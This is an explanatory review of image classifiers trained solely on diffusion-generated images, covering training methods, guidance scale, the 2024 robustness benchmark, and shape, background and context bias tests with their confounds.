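# Robustness of Image Classifiers Trained Only on Diffusion-Generated Images

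## How classifiers are trained on generated images alone

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "goldfish" or "shopping cart". Engineers train one by showing a neural network many labelled pictures and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the output matches the labels. These pictures have usually been photographs. The best-known collection, ImageNet-1K, holds about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and assembling such a collection takes a lot of money and labour.

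Text-to-image diffusion models can avoid that labour. They turn random noise into an image step by step, guided by a written prompt. The prompt also supplies the label, so an image generated from the prompt "goldfish" is labelled "goldfish". Since 2022, several research groups have trained classifiers only on such images. A synthetic-only model is a classifier whose training images all come from an image generator, and its real-data baseline is a comparable classifier trained on photographs.

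A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered real test images it labels correctly. Robustness is how well it performs under harder conditions, such as when snow or JPEG compression has degraded the image, an adversary has altered the pixels, or the object appears against an unlikely background. Researchers often also include how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. All of these tests are harder for models trained only on generated images, because every real photograph already differs in kind from their training data.

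### From a prompt to a labelled picture

Most of the research uses Stable Diffusion, a generator whose weights anyone can download. *Fake it till you make it* (Sariyildiz, Alahari and colleagues, 2022) describes its three parts. The first is an autoencoder, usually called the VAE (variational autoencoder). Its encoder compresses a picture into a much smaller grid of numbers, the latent representation, and its decoder expands the grid back into pixels. The second part, the denoiser, works only on the compressed grids, which saves much computation. The third, the text encoder, turns the prompt into numbers the denoiser can use.

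During the generator's training, the encoder compresses a captioned image into a grid, the training procedure mixes random noise into the grid, and the denoiser learns to estimate that noise from the noisy grid and the caption. To make a new image, the generator starts from a grid of pure noise. The denoiser uses the prompt to estimate the noise in the grid, and the generator removes part of it, repeating this process 50 times by default. The decoder then turns the finished grid into an image. Because every generated image passes through the decoder, the classifier's training set lacks any fine detail that the decoder cannot reproduce.

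*StableRep* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2023) describes image generation as a function G(t, z) of a text t and a starting noise z. Changing the noise while keeping the text fixed produces a different picture of the same thing, so one prompt can yield as many examples of a class as time and hardware allow.

An image's label comes from its prompt and may not match what the picture shows. When Sariyildiz and colleagues prompted for "papillon", which in ImageNet is a breed of toy spaniel, they got butterflies. When their prompts also named a background, some pictures lacked the object. They kept such pictures in the training set and argued that some of this noise may even help, as deliberately distorting training images does.

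### The guidance scale

The user of the generator also sets a number called the guidance scale. At each step the denoiser makes two estimates of the noise, one with the prompt and one without it, and the generator combines them:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = w\,\epsilon(t, z) + (1 - w)\,\epsilon(z)$$

Here z is the current noisy grid, t is the prompt and w is the guidance scale. At w = 1 the second term vanishes and the generator follows the estimate made with the prompt. At Stable Diffusion's default of 7.5, it takes 7.5 times that estimate and subtracts 6.5 times the estimate made without the prompt, which exaggerates whatever the prompt contributes. The pictures then fit the prompt better and look cleaner, but they also look more alike.

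Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now*, put numbers on this exchange. They generated sets of 1.3 million pictures of the ImageNet classes, trained the same kind of classifier on each set and tested it on real ImageNet photographs. To measure recognisability, they had an existing ImageNet classifier label a sample of the generated pictures, and scored how well its labels agreed with the intended classes. To measure diversity, they computed how widely the pictures of one class spread out in that classifier's feature space, the space of internal descriptions it computes before deciding on a class. With bare class names as prompts and Stable Diffusion as the generator, they found:

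| Guidance scale | Recognisability | Diversity | Accuracy on real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.499 | 0.778 | 48.10% |
| 3 | 0.697 | 0.644 | 44.91% |
| 7.5 | 0.780 | 0.541 | 31.21% |
| 10 | 0.787 | 0.524 | 26.13% |

Someone who chose training images because they look good would probably pick a setting from the lower half of this table and get a much worse classifier.

The best guidance scale varies with the training setup, though. In the StableRep experiments, which used one image for each of some three million web captions, it was about 8 for one method of learning without class labels and 6 for another. These values are probably this high partly because the captions were varied, so the images depended less on random noise for their variety. The training method seems to matter too, since Fan and colleagues also used one image per web caption but got their best results at 1.5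 for a model that learns from images and captions together, although they tried nothing above 2.5.

### Supervised training: the class name is the label

The most direct method is to train a classifier as usual, but on generated images instead of photographs. For each class, the researcher writes a prompt containing the class name, generates images from it and labels them with that class. The network assigns each image a probability for every class. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which here is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label.

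Sariyildiz and colleagues made copies of ImageNet in this way, with as many images in each class as the original, and trained a ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, from scratch. To keep butterflies out of the class "papillon", which is a dog breed, they added information to the prompts from WordNet, a dictionary database with an entry for each ImageNet class. One form of prompt appends the dictionary definition. Another has the form "class, hypernym inside place", where the hypernym is the next more general term ("toy spaniel" for "papillon") and the place is one of 365 kinds of scene. This second form puts the objects against many backgrounds, some of them unrealistic.

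On all 1,000 classes, at the default guidance scale of 7.5, the prompt with a place gave 30.1% accuracy on real photographs and the prompt with a definition gave 26.2%. Lowering the guidance scale to 2 raised the definition prompt's accuracy to 42.9%. Cropping and distorting the training images more heavily also helped more with synthetic images than with photographs. On a subset of 100 classes, it raised a synthetic-only model's accuracy from 28.4% to 43.1%, but the real-data baseline's only from 86.6% to 87.4%.

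Fan and colleagues used the same approach with a ViT-B, a mid-sized vision transformer, which cuts an image into small square patches and processes them together. They trained it on up to 64 million generated images, with prompts ranging from bare class names to full captions. They also trained the same network on real ImageNet photographs with the same settings, so their comparisons isolate the effect of the images fairly well. As the training sets grew, the supervised classifier improved more slowly with generated images than with photographs. They attributed this mainly to classes that the generator cannot draw correctly.

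### Self-supervised training: pictures from one prompt match

Self-supervised methods train a network without class labels. The network turns each picture into a vector, a list of numbers, and training pulls the vectors of matching pictures together while pushing the others apart. With photographs, usually the only way to get a match without human help is to crop the same photograph twice, as SimCLR, a standard self-supervised method, does. A generator provides another way, because two pictures made from the same prompt with different noise should show the same thing.

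StableRep builds its training loss on this idea. Take one picture with vector a, the anchor, and compare it with the vectors b₁ to b_K of the other pictures in the batch. The model's guess at which of them match is

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(a \cdot b_i / \tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(a \cdot b_j / \tau)}$$

where τ is a constant that makes the guess sharper or softer. The true distribution p gives equal shares to all pictures from the anchor's prompt and zero to the rest. The loss is the cross-entropy between the two, minus the sum of p_i log q_i, and it is smallest when q equals p. In the main experiments a batch held about 8,200 pictures, six for each caption. An anchor thus had five partners with a share of one fifth each, and the network had to pick them out from thousands of others.

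The prompts for StableRep were captions that people had written for real images on the web. In *Learning Vision from Models Rivals Learning Vision from Data*, Tian, Fan and colleagues (2023) replaced the human captions with synthetic ones. For their model, SynCLR, they collected a list of concepts, including all the ImageNet-1K class names, and had the language model Llama 2 write 150 million captions about them. Stable Diffusion then generated four images per caption at a guidance scale of 2.5, or 600 million in all. SynCLR still trains mainly by matching images that share a caption, but it adds other tasks, such as predicting the content of hidden patches.

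An example in the SynCLR paper compares how three methods group four images, two of a golden retriever on a bicycle and two of a golden retriever in a house made of sushi. Supervised training treats all four as one class, and SimCLR treats each as unrelated to the others. SynCLR pairs the images that share a caption, which encourages the model to represent the bicycle and the sushi as well as the dog. When each method was trained on the same generated images without the extra tasks, matching by caption reached 75.3% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 71.9% for supervised training and 63.6% for SimCLR.

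All of those percentages come from classifiers whose final layer was trained on real, labelled ImageNet photographs. A self-supervised network turns images into vectors but doesn't assign them to classes such as "goldfish". To make a classifier, researchers freeze the network, now called the backbone, and train one final layer, called a linear probe, to map the vectors to classes.

### Image-text training: pictures match their prompts

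The remaining method is modeled on CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the web. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for texts, and training makes each image's vector similar to that of its own text and dissimilar to those of the other texts in the batch. The model can then classify images without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and the model picks the class whose text vector is closest to the image's vector. A synthetic version needs only prompts, because each prompt serves as the text for the image generated from it.

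Fan and colleagues took the 371 million captions that were still usable from LAION-400M, a public collection of web images paired with text. They replaced all the original images with images they generated using Stable Diffusion at a guidance scale of 1.5. The model trained on these generated images and the original captions is known in later work as SynCLIP.

For *SynthCLIP*, Hammoud, Itani and colleagues (2024) generated both the captions and the images. They started with a bank of more than 500,000 concepts, such as "cat", "Eiffel Tower" and "love", and asked a language model to write captions of at most 15 words about each. They then removed some captions so that common concepts would not crowd out rare ones, and used Stable Diffusion to generate images from the rest. Each image took 0.9 seconds on one A100 graphics processor, so 30 million images take roughly 310 processor-days, or about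 a week on their cluster of 48. Trained on 30 million generated pairs, SynthCLIP reached 30.5% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. With 8.8 million generated pairs it reached only 18.5%, while a CLIP model trained on the same number of real pairs reached 33.6%.

### The 2024 benchmark

The studies above mostly measured how accurate synthetic-only models are and how well their features transfer to new tasks. Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest test of these models' robustness in *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?*, where they call them "synthetic clones". They compared four existing models, covering all three routes, with nine real-data baselines on calibration, recognition of unfamiliar images, robustness to adversarial perturbations and common corruptions, and reliance on context, shape and background.

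| Route | Model | Training images | Clean accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Synthetic ResNet50 | 1.2 million generated | 42.89% |
| | ResNet50 | 1.2 million real | 80.12% |
| | Synthetic ViT-B | 16 million generated | 50.96% |
| | ViT-B | 1.2 million real | 76.78% |
| | DeiT-III | 1.2 million real | 84.59% |
| | Swin-B | 1.2 million real | 83.08% |
| | ConvNeXt | 1.2 million real | 85.52% |
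| Self-supervised | SynCLR | 600 million generated | 80.46% |
| | MoCo v3 | 1.2 million real | 76.66% |
| | MAE | 1.2 million real | 67.59% |
| | DINOv2 | 142 million real | 84.49% |
| Image-text | SynCLIP | 371 million generated | 55.11% |
| | CLIP | 400 million real | 68.27% |

DeiT-III and Swin-B are transformers like ViT-B, and ConvNeXt is a modernised convolutional network. MoCo v3 learns by matching views of the same photograph, MAE learns by filling in hidden patches, and DINOv2 combines such tasks. The table uses an open reimplementation of CLIP, not OpenAI's original. The self-supervised models, including SynCLR, have a final layer fitted on ImageNet photographs, while SynCLIP and CLIP classify zero-shot.

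The four synthetic-only models date from 2022 and 2023 and were trained on images from the generators of those years. The benchmark's figures reflect what was possible then and provide little direct evidence about a classifier trained on images from a 2026 generator.

Clean accuracy varies so widely in this table that accuracy on altered images alone would be misleading. Singh and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is accuracy on altered images divided by clean accuracy. The synthetic ViT-B averaged 25.37% on a selection of ten common corruptions and 50.96% on clean images, a ratio of 0.498. The real-data ViT-B fell from 76.78% to 53.55%, a ratio of 0.697. The two models lost similar amounts in percentage points, about 26 and 23, but the synthetic-only model lost a much larger share of its clean accuracy. It makes sense to read the ratio alongside the raw accuracies,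 because a model that correctly classifies 10% of clean images and 8% of altered ones scores 0.8 but is still useless.

### What the comparison cannot separate

Only SynCLR's backbone was trained solely on generated pictures. Its final layer was fitted on real photographs, which may account for much of its 80.46%, so the score is not clear evidence that generated pictures alone can produce a better classifier than photographs. Sariyildiz and colleagues found that one of their own models reached 42.9% with a final layer trained on generated pictures and 70.4% with one fitted on real ImageNet photographs. Similarly, in the SynCLR study, a CLIP-style model trained on SynCLR's pictures reached 44.4% zero-shot and 78.3% with a final layer fitted on ImageNet. SynCLR's training method therefore shouldn't be credited with its whole lead over the supervised models, which scored 42.89% and 50.96%.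 The comparison with MoCo v3, MAE and DINOv2 is fairer in this respect, because their final layers were also fitted on photographs.

The comparison is less fair in other respects. SynCLR had about 500 times as many training images as MoCo v3. DINOv2 was trained on 142 million images, although Singh and colleagues describe it as trained on ImageNet-1K, and its ViT-B version also learned by imitating a larger model. An advantage for SynCLR over MoCo v3 could come from the generated images, their number or the training method, and the benchmark does not separate these effects.

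The supervised baselines come from a public library of pretrained models, so their training recipes differ from those of the synthetic-only models. Such differences can change accuracy by several points. Sariyildiz and colleagues list one ResNet50 trained on ImageNet photographs at 76.1% and another, trained with an improved recipe, at 80.1%, about the same as the benchmark's baseline of 80.12%. But recipes are unlikely to explain most of the gap in clean accuracy. Fan and colleagues trained separate ViT-B models on real and generated images with the same settings, then tested them on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs of the same classes. The model trained on 1.3 million real photographs scored 68.8%, and the one trained on 16 million images generated from class names alone scored 45.6%. This 23-point gap is close to the benchmark's 26-point gap.

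The image-text models are more closely matched, since SynCLIP and CLIP were trained on similar numbers of pairs. Fan and colleagues also trained a counterpart to SynCLIP on the same 371 million captions, paired with their original images. They measured 66.8% for the counterpart and 55.7% for SynCLIP. That gap is 11 points, compared with 13 in the benchmark, so most of the benchmark gap seems to come from the images.

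Some descriptions in the benchmark also do not fit the models it tested. Singh and colleagues write that both supervised synthetic-only models learned from about one million images, but elsewhere they give 16 million for the ViT-B. Its accuracy of 50.96% matches their own result for the 16-million version trained on bare class names (51%), not the one-million version (44%). They describe the prompts of the synthetic ResNet50 as "class, hypernym inside place", but its 42.89% matches the model that Sariyildiz and colleagues trained with dictionary definitions at a guidance scale of 2. They also say that a language model wrote SynCLIP's captions, which is true of SynthCLIP, whereas SynCLIP used web captions. These mismatches do not change the measured scores, but they matter to anyone trying to trace a weakness to a particular kind of prompt.

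One last confound affects every synthetic-only model, however carefully a study is designed, because the generator learned from real images. Stable Diffusion learned from photographs in a web collection of roughly two billion captioned images. Sariyildiz and colleagues therefore describe their method as a form of distillation, in which a classifier extracts knowledge from the generator. The synthetic ResNet50 was trained on no photographs, but it drew indirectly on far more of them than the 1.2 million used to train its baseline.

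## Tests of finished models: shape, background and context bias

A model can correctly label a photograph of a cat from the cat's outline, its fur or the sofa underneath it. These clues mostly agree in ordinary photographs, so clean accuracy doesn't show which of them the model uses. Researchers therefore test models on images where the clues conflict. Tests of synthetic-only models have used images in which an object's shape conflicts with its surface texture, images with swapped backgrounds, and photographs of objects in unusual settings.

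### The cue-conflict test

Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced the cue-conflict test in 2019. They used neural style transfer, which applies the surface patterns of one picture to another, to make about 1,200 images in 16 everyday classes such as cat, bottle and airplane. Each image combines the shape of one class with the texture of another, for example a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. The test shows whether a model classifies that image by its shape, as a cat, or by its texture, as an elephant.

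A model may also give some third answer. The score ignores those images, as Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) explain in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*. If a model classifies some number of images by shape and some number by texture, then

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

Suppose a model classifies 360 of the 1,200 images by shape, 240 by texture and 600 as something else. Its shape bias is 60%, because it classified 360 of the 600 images in the first two groups by shape. If another model classifies 45 by shape, 15 by texture and 1,140 as something else, its shape bias is 75%, even though it recognised either cue in only one image out of twenty. Wolff and colleagues warn that the score does not account for accuracy, which matters here because most synthetic-only models are much less accurate than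 their baselines.

When an image's shape and texture conflict, people classify it by shape about 96% of the time. Networks trained on photographs often classify it by texture instead. A standard ResNet50 does so on 70–80% of trials, according to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025).

### How synthetic-only models score

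There was some reason to expect generated images to make this worse, because image generators leave faint, fine-grained artefacts that a classifier could learn to rely on. These artefacts are stronger in images from generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of generator, than in those from diffusion models.

Singh and colleagues found the reverse. SynCLIP had the highest shape bias of all 13 models in their benchmark, and the synthetic ViT-B scored above every other supervised model and every self-supervised one. SynCLR was about level with MoCo v3 and ahead of MAE. These results appear only in a chart, but follow-up experiments in the same paper give 58% for SynCLIP and 56% for the synthetic ViT-B. Both models therefore classify by shape slightly more often than by texture, but still far less often than people do.

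In a fairer comparison from the follow-up experiments, Singh and colleagues measured shape bias in image-text models that Fan and colleagues had trained on the same web captions, paired with either generated images or the original ones. With 64 million pairs, shape bias was 54% for models trained on generated images and 51% for those trained on the originals. With 371 million, it was 58% and 52%. The models trained on generated images also scored higher at the two sizes in between. Since the captions were the same, the images probably caused the difference, which was only three to eight points.

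The synthetic ViT-B's lead is harder to interpret because the model was trained on 16 million images and its supervised baselines on only 1.2 million. A version trained on one million generated images had a shape bias of only 39%, and the score ranged from 33% to 71% across all the prompts and dataset sizes tested. The number of images may well have contributed as much to the lead as the fact that they were generated.

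### Does a lack of texture explain the scores?

Singh and colleagues suggest that generated images vary a lot in shape but perhaps little in texture, which would make a network rely more on shape. But uniform texture within a class might make a network rely more on texture. If every generated cat had the same fur, for example, fur would be an unusually reliable sign of a cat. The explanation is more plausible if generated textures are faint or similar across classes, because they would then carry little information about the class.

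An experiment with much stranger images supports that version. *Harnessing Synthetic Datasets* (Benarous, Anagnostidis and colleagues, 2023) trained small networks on six sets of 95,000 artificial images. One set consisted of fractals. Four came from a GAN with random, untrained weights, which produces abstract patterns, and the last came from a GAN trained on computer-graphics patterns. The researchers then passed the cue-conflict images through each network and found each image's five nearest neighbours in the network's feature space. The neighbours' labels gave one guess at the image's shape class and another at its texture class, and shape bias was the share of correct guesses that were about shape.

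Networks trained on images from the plainest of the untrained GANs had the highest shape bias. Those images were statistically the furthest from real photographs and looked the smoothest, so Benarous and colleagues suspect that they contained too little fine texture to teach a preference for it. But the networks that best recognised objects in Tiny ImageNet, a small set of real photographs, had learned from the GAN trained on graphics patterns, whose images were supposedly the most diverse.

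Singh and colleagues cite this work as similar to their own result. The similarity is loose, because none of the six sets contained pictures of recognisable objects, but the work does show that a high shape bias can result from something missing in the training images.

### Does the classifier inherit the generator's preferences?

Another possible explanation is that the generator itself has a shape bias, which classifiers pick up from its images. A diffusion model can serve as a classifier without extra training. The user adds noise to a photograph, has the denoiser estimate that noise once for each class name, and picks the class with the smallest error. In *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023), Priyank Jaini, Kevin Clark and Robert Geirhos tested three image generators as classifiers on the cue-conflict images. Google's Imagen had a shape bias of 99%, Stable Diffusion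 93% and Parti, another Google model, 92%. Individual people range from 92% to 99%.

These scores may depend less on image generation than they seem to, which would weaken their support for inheritance. Imagen shrinks its input to 64 × 64 pixels, which removes fine texture much as a blur does. Wolff and colleagues applied the same kind of shrinking, and separately a blur, to the input images of a large CLIP model that has no generative part. Its shape bias rose steadily from 60% as they removed more detail, by enough to account for Imagen's score. They did not run this analysis on Stable Diffusion, which produced the training images for most synthetic-only models.

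The training objective does not seem to explain the scores either. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained 11 versions of one network on the same data, varying only the balance between learning to model the images and learning to predict their labels. Shape bias came closest to the human figure at an intermediate balance rather than in the purely generative version.

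Even if generators have a useful preference, it may not pass to a classifier trained on their images. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) trained diffusion models from scratch and used them directly as classifiers. They tested them on Waterbirds, a dataset in which land birds usually appear over land and water birds over water. On the group of images with the lowest accuracy, the diffusion classifier scored 79.4% and an ordinary classifier 32.2%. Li and colleagues explain that a generative model has to account for the whole image, while an ordinary classifier can stop learning once an easy clue separates the classes. A supervised synthetic-only model is an ordinary classifier, so it can take the same shortcuts.

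The most direct evidence comes from *Low-Biased General Annotated Dataset Generation* (2024), in which Jiang, Wang and colleagues trained the same two networks with the same settings on ImageNet photographs and on four synthetic versions of ImageNet. All four versions were made with Stable Diffusion 1.5. One used the generator unchanged, with class names as prompts. Two others, GenRobust and RealFake, are public datasets from 2023 whose makers had adapted the generator to ImageNet photographs.

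For the fourth version, their own lbGen, they fine-tuned the generator using only the 1,000 class names and judged its images with CLIP. One part of the training loss pushes the images as a whole towards the region of CLIP's feature space where the class names lie. Another pushes each image towards the description "photo of" its class, and a third penalises poor image quality. The idea is that a class name specifies the object but no particular background or style.

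Their texture score, which they call texture inclination, comes from the cue-conflict images and rises as a model leans more towards texture:

| Training images | Clean accuracy, ResNet50 | Texture inclination, ResNet50 | Texture inclination, ViT-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 76.2% | 60.9% | 67.0% |
| Unchanged Stable Diffusion | 45.8% | 60.7% | 63.8% |
| GenRobust | 43.4% | 62.8% | 65.7% |
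| RealFake | 69.8% | 69.2% | 70.6% |
| lbGen | 46.1% | 56.1% | 57.2% |

Training on images from the unchanged Stable Diffusion lowered texture bias by only 0.2 points for the ResNet50 and 3.2 points for the ViT-S (a smaller relative of ViT-B). The effect should have been clearer if classifiers inherited the generator's 93% shape bias. Training on RealFake, which was made with the same base generator, raised texture bias considerably. How people adapt and prompt a generator therefore seems to matter more than any bias of the generator itself.

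These figures are also broadly consistent with the benchmark if texture inclination is 100% minus shape bias. The ViT-B trained on one million generated images has a shape bias of 39%, so its texture inclination would be 61%, close to the scores for unchanged Stable Diffusion here. This strengthens the suspicion that the 16-million-image model's high score is partly due to the size of its training set.

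### A contrast: simulated images of cars and streets

Training on synthetic images does not always make models rely more on shape. In *Texture-Shape Bias Balancing for Robust Synthetic-to-Real Semantic Segmentation*, Stillger, Hamscher and colleagues (2026) studied three networks that assign a class to every pixel of a near-infrared camera image. They trained the networks separately on synthetic images of car interiors, on street scenes from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* and, for comparison, on real near-infrared images.

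Their shape score doesn't use cue-conflict images. They made one copy of the real test images with most of the texture smoothed away, and another with the image cut up and shuffled so that texture remained but shape did not. With Q_S as a network's performance on the smoothed images and Q_T as its performance on the shuffled ones, the score is

$$S = \frac{Q_S/s}{Q_S/s + Q_T/t}$$

where s and t are the average performances of all the networks in the study. A higher score means more reliance on shape.

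| Network | Car interior, trained on real images | Car interior, trained on synthetic images | Street, trained on real images | Street, trained on game images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3+ | 0.620 | 0.296 | 0.371 | 0.430 |
| SegFormer | 0.489 | 0.394 | 0.431 | 0.301 |
| Mask2Former | 0.410 | 0.399 | 0.537 | 0.601 |

Stillger and colleagues conclude that training only on synthetic images makes networks depend on texture. On car interiors, this clearly holds for two of the three networks, while the third barely changed. On street scenes, only SegFormer became more dependent on texture. The other two scored higher on shape after training on game images, apparently because the game's colour textures helped so little on near-infrared pictures that performance on the shuffled images collapsed. They had not necessarily become better at recognising shapes.

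Using a diffusion model to restyle the synthetic images as near-infrared pictures raised the shape score in five of the six cases. Repainting the images in the styles of random artworks also raised DeepLabV3+'s shape score on car interiors, from 0.296 to 0.513, but did not improve its accuracy on real images.

This study provides little direct evidence about classifiers trained on diffusion images. Its original training images did not come from a diffusion model, and its networks started from pretrained weights and learned to label pixels rather than name one object. However, it is evidence against any general rule that training on synthetic images makes networks favour shape.

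### Does the test measure shape?

A model's shape bias can rise because it has become better at using shape or worse at using texture. Doshi and colleagues demonstrated the problem by changing the test images. In the original images, the conflicting texture covers both the object and the background. When they removed it only from the background, shape bias rose substantially across 86 networks, although the networks and the objects' shapes had not changed.

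They also built a test that a model cannot pass by ignoring texture. They used a diffusion model to make pairs of pictures from the same 16 square pieces, which form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A model gets credit for a pair only if it recognises both pictures. Training on restyled images and training against adversarial perturbations both increased shape bias considerably but hardly improved the score on this test. Across the 86 networks, reliance on the object rather than the background had a correlation of only 0.32 with shape bias, compared with 0.76 with the test score. None of the networks was trained only on synthetic images, so it is unknown whether such models recognise whole shapes better than their baselines.

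Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object to the test more fundamentally in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (CNNs are convolutional networks such as ResNet50). They point out that the "texture" in cue-conflict images also carries colour and pieces of outline, and has an advantage over the shape because it fills the background. The human participants chose their answers by clicking on icons showing each class's outline, which may have nudged them towards shape.

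Their alternative is to remove one kind of information at a time and see how much accuracy remains. Cutting an image into 9 squares and shuffling them disrupts its overall shape, and doing the same with 36 squares also breaks up smaller parts. A smoothing filter that preserves edges removes texture, and conversion to greyscale removes colour. They tested people and networks on 800 images, with these results as a share of accuracy on the originals:

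| | 9 squares shuffled | 36 squares shuffled | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet50 kept most of its accuracy when texture was removed and lost most of it when small parts were broken up. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend on local shape, such as the outline of an ear, rather than texture. They acknowledge that none of the methods removes only one feature. For instance, shuffling 36 squares also destroys the overall shape and adds artificial edges.

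The two tests also measure different things. A network may classify well without texture and still follow texture when it conflicts with shape, so these results do not refute the original cue-conflict findings, but they do change how to interpret them. SynCLIP's shape bias of 58% means that it is less easily misled by a mixture of texture, colour and small contours, which is a weaker claim than saying it recognises objects by their overall shape. A higher shape bias also does not guarantee robustness. The ViT-B trained on synthetic images loses a larger share of its accuracy to common corruptions than the ViT-B trained on real images.

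### Swapped backgrounds

Boats are usually on water, so a classifier can label many boats correctly from the water alone. To measure this kind of reliance, Singh and colleagues used a set of ImageNet photographs in nine broad classes, along with two edited versions. In both versions the object has been cut out and pasted onto a new background. In Mixed-Same the background comes from another picture of the same class, and in Mixed-Rand from a picture of a different class. The background gap is the difference in accuracy:

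$$\text{BG-Gap} = \text{Acc}_{\text{Mixed-Same}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{Mixed-Rand}}$$

Both versions contain pasted objects, so the gap in accuracy between them should reflect only the effect of a misleading background. The last column below shows this gap divided by Mixed-Same accuracy.

| Model | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | BG-Gap (points) | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic ResNet50 | 66.44% | 44.35% | 35.83% | 8.52 | 19.2% |
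| ResNet50 | 95.43% | 87.04% | 81.36% | 5.68 | 6.5% |
| Synthetic ViT-B | 87.70% | 77.01% | 71.60% | 5.41 | 7.0% |
| ViT-B | 95.98% | 87.53% | 79.63% | 7.90 | 9.0% |
| DeiT-III | 97.70% | 93.28% | 89.98% | 3.31 | 3.5% |
| Swin-B | 96.57% | 88.32% | 82.57% | 5.75 | 6.5% |
| ConvNeXt | 97.98% | 93.95% | 90.40% | 3.56 | 3.8% |
| SynCLR | 96.22% | 86.59% | 80.37% | 6.22 | 7.2% |
| MoCo v3 | 95.01% | 83.63% | 74.17% | 9.46 | 11.3% |
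| MAE | 57.36% | 46.47% | 40.57% | 5.90 | 12.7% |
| DINOv2 | 97.95% | 91.93% | 85.95% | 5.98 | 6.5% |
| SynCLIP | 84.79% | 71.16% | 65.83% | 5.33 | 7.5% |
| CLIP | 93.31% | 83.09% | 77.19% | 5.90 | 7.1% |

The synthetic ResNet50 is less robust to changed backgrounds than Singh and colleagues suggest when they conclude that synthetic-only models are on a par with strong baselines and that all the models cope well. Its gap is less than three points larger than that of the real-data ResNet50, but its accuracy was much lower to begin with. It loses 19% of its correct answers when the background is misleading, compared with 7% for the real-data model. SynCLIP's small advantage over CLIP also disappears when the gap is expressed as a share of correct answers. The synthetic ViT-B and SynCLR still look better than ViT-B and MoCo v3 on either measure.

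The gap also omits the accuracy lost between the original photographs and Mixed-Same, where the new background still fits the class. The ResNet50 trained on synthetic images loses 22 points at this step, and the one trained on real images loses 8. SynCLIP loses about 14 points and CLIP 10. Some synthetic-only models therefore seem to have more trouble with cut-and-paste images in general.

A one-point difference in the gap between two models could easily be noise. Each edited set has about 4,050 images, so chance alone can shift an accuracy near 80% by roughly half a point in either direction. Training runs also differ. In the follow-up experiments, which print the gap on a scale ten times smaller, the gap for CLIP models trained on original images falls from about 7.6 points with 128 million pairs to 5.7 with 256 million, then rises to 7.2 with 371 million.

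### Unusual settings

Cut-and-paste pictures look artificial, so Singh and colleagues also used FOCUS (Familiar Objects in Common and Uncommon Settings), a collection of about 21,000 images. Each image has labels for the object, the time of day, the location and the weather. An airplane on a runway is a common combination, while an airplane in a forest has one uncommon attribute. If snow is also unusual for airplanes, an airplane in a snowy forest has two. The context score compares accuracy on images with k uncommon attributes, the set P_k, with accuracy on images that have none:

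$$CB_k = \frac{\text{Acc}(P_k)}{\text{Acc}(P_0)}$$

CB stands for context bias, but a higher value means that the model depends less on context.

| Model | CB₁ | CB₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic ResNet50 | 62.33% | 44.49% |
| ResNet50 | 61.27% | 38.70% |
| Synthetic ViT-B | 66.13% | 50.29% |
| ViT-B | 67.21% | 49.71% |
| DeiT-III | 68.19% | 55.19% |
| Swin-B | 68.83% | 54.85% |
| ConvNeXt | 70.20% | 55.57% |
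| SynCLR | 70.04% | 58.42% |
| MoCo v3 | 62.29% | 44.95% |
| MAE | 59.75% | 46.53% |
| DINOv2 | 69.11% | 54.46% |
| SynCLIP | 71.47% | 54.39% |
| CLIP | 76.77% | 63.09% |

The results differ by training method. With two uncommon attributes, SynCLR, trained on synthetic images, keeps 58.42% of its accuracy, while MoCo v3, trained on photographs, keeps 44.95%. Among the image-text models, the one trained on photographs does better, with CLIP keeping 63.09% and SynCLIP 54.39%. The synthetic ViT-B keeps about the same share as its baseline. The synthetic ResNet50 keeps more than its baseline, but the benchmark reports only these ratios, and a weak model can have a high ratio because its accuracy on common images is also low.

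SynCLR's captions may have helped, because they place each object in many settings, which should make the setting a less reliable clue to the object. The size of its training set may also matter, since SynCLR and DINOv2 both trained on far more images than MoCo v3, and DINOv2 comes much closer to SynCLR than MoCo v3 does.

The image-text result depends on the size of the training set. Among the models trained on identical captions, CB₂ with 64 million pairs was 58% for generated images and 52% for the original photographs. With 371 million pairs, it was 54% for generated images and 61% for photographs. More photographs appear to have helped with unusual settings, while more generated images did not, possibly because a larger web collection contains more odd scenes, whereas the generator tends to draw a typical scene even when the caption allows others.

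The experiment by Jiang and colleagues again provides the closest match between generated images and photographs for supervised models. Their context score is the average of CB₁, CB₂ and CB₃:

| Training images | Context score, ResNet50 | Context score, ViT-S | BG-Gap, ResNet50 | BG-Gap, ViT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 60.0% | 61.8% | 6.8 | 6.7 |
| Unchanged Stable Diffusion | 55.3% | 55.5% | 8.0 | 7.8 |
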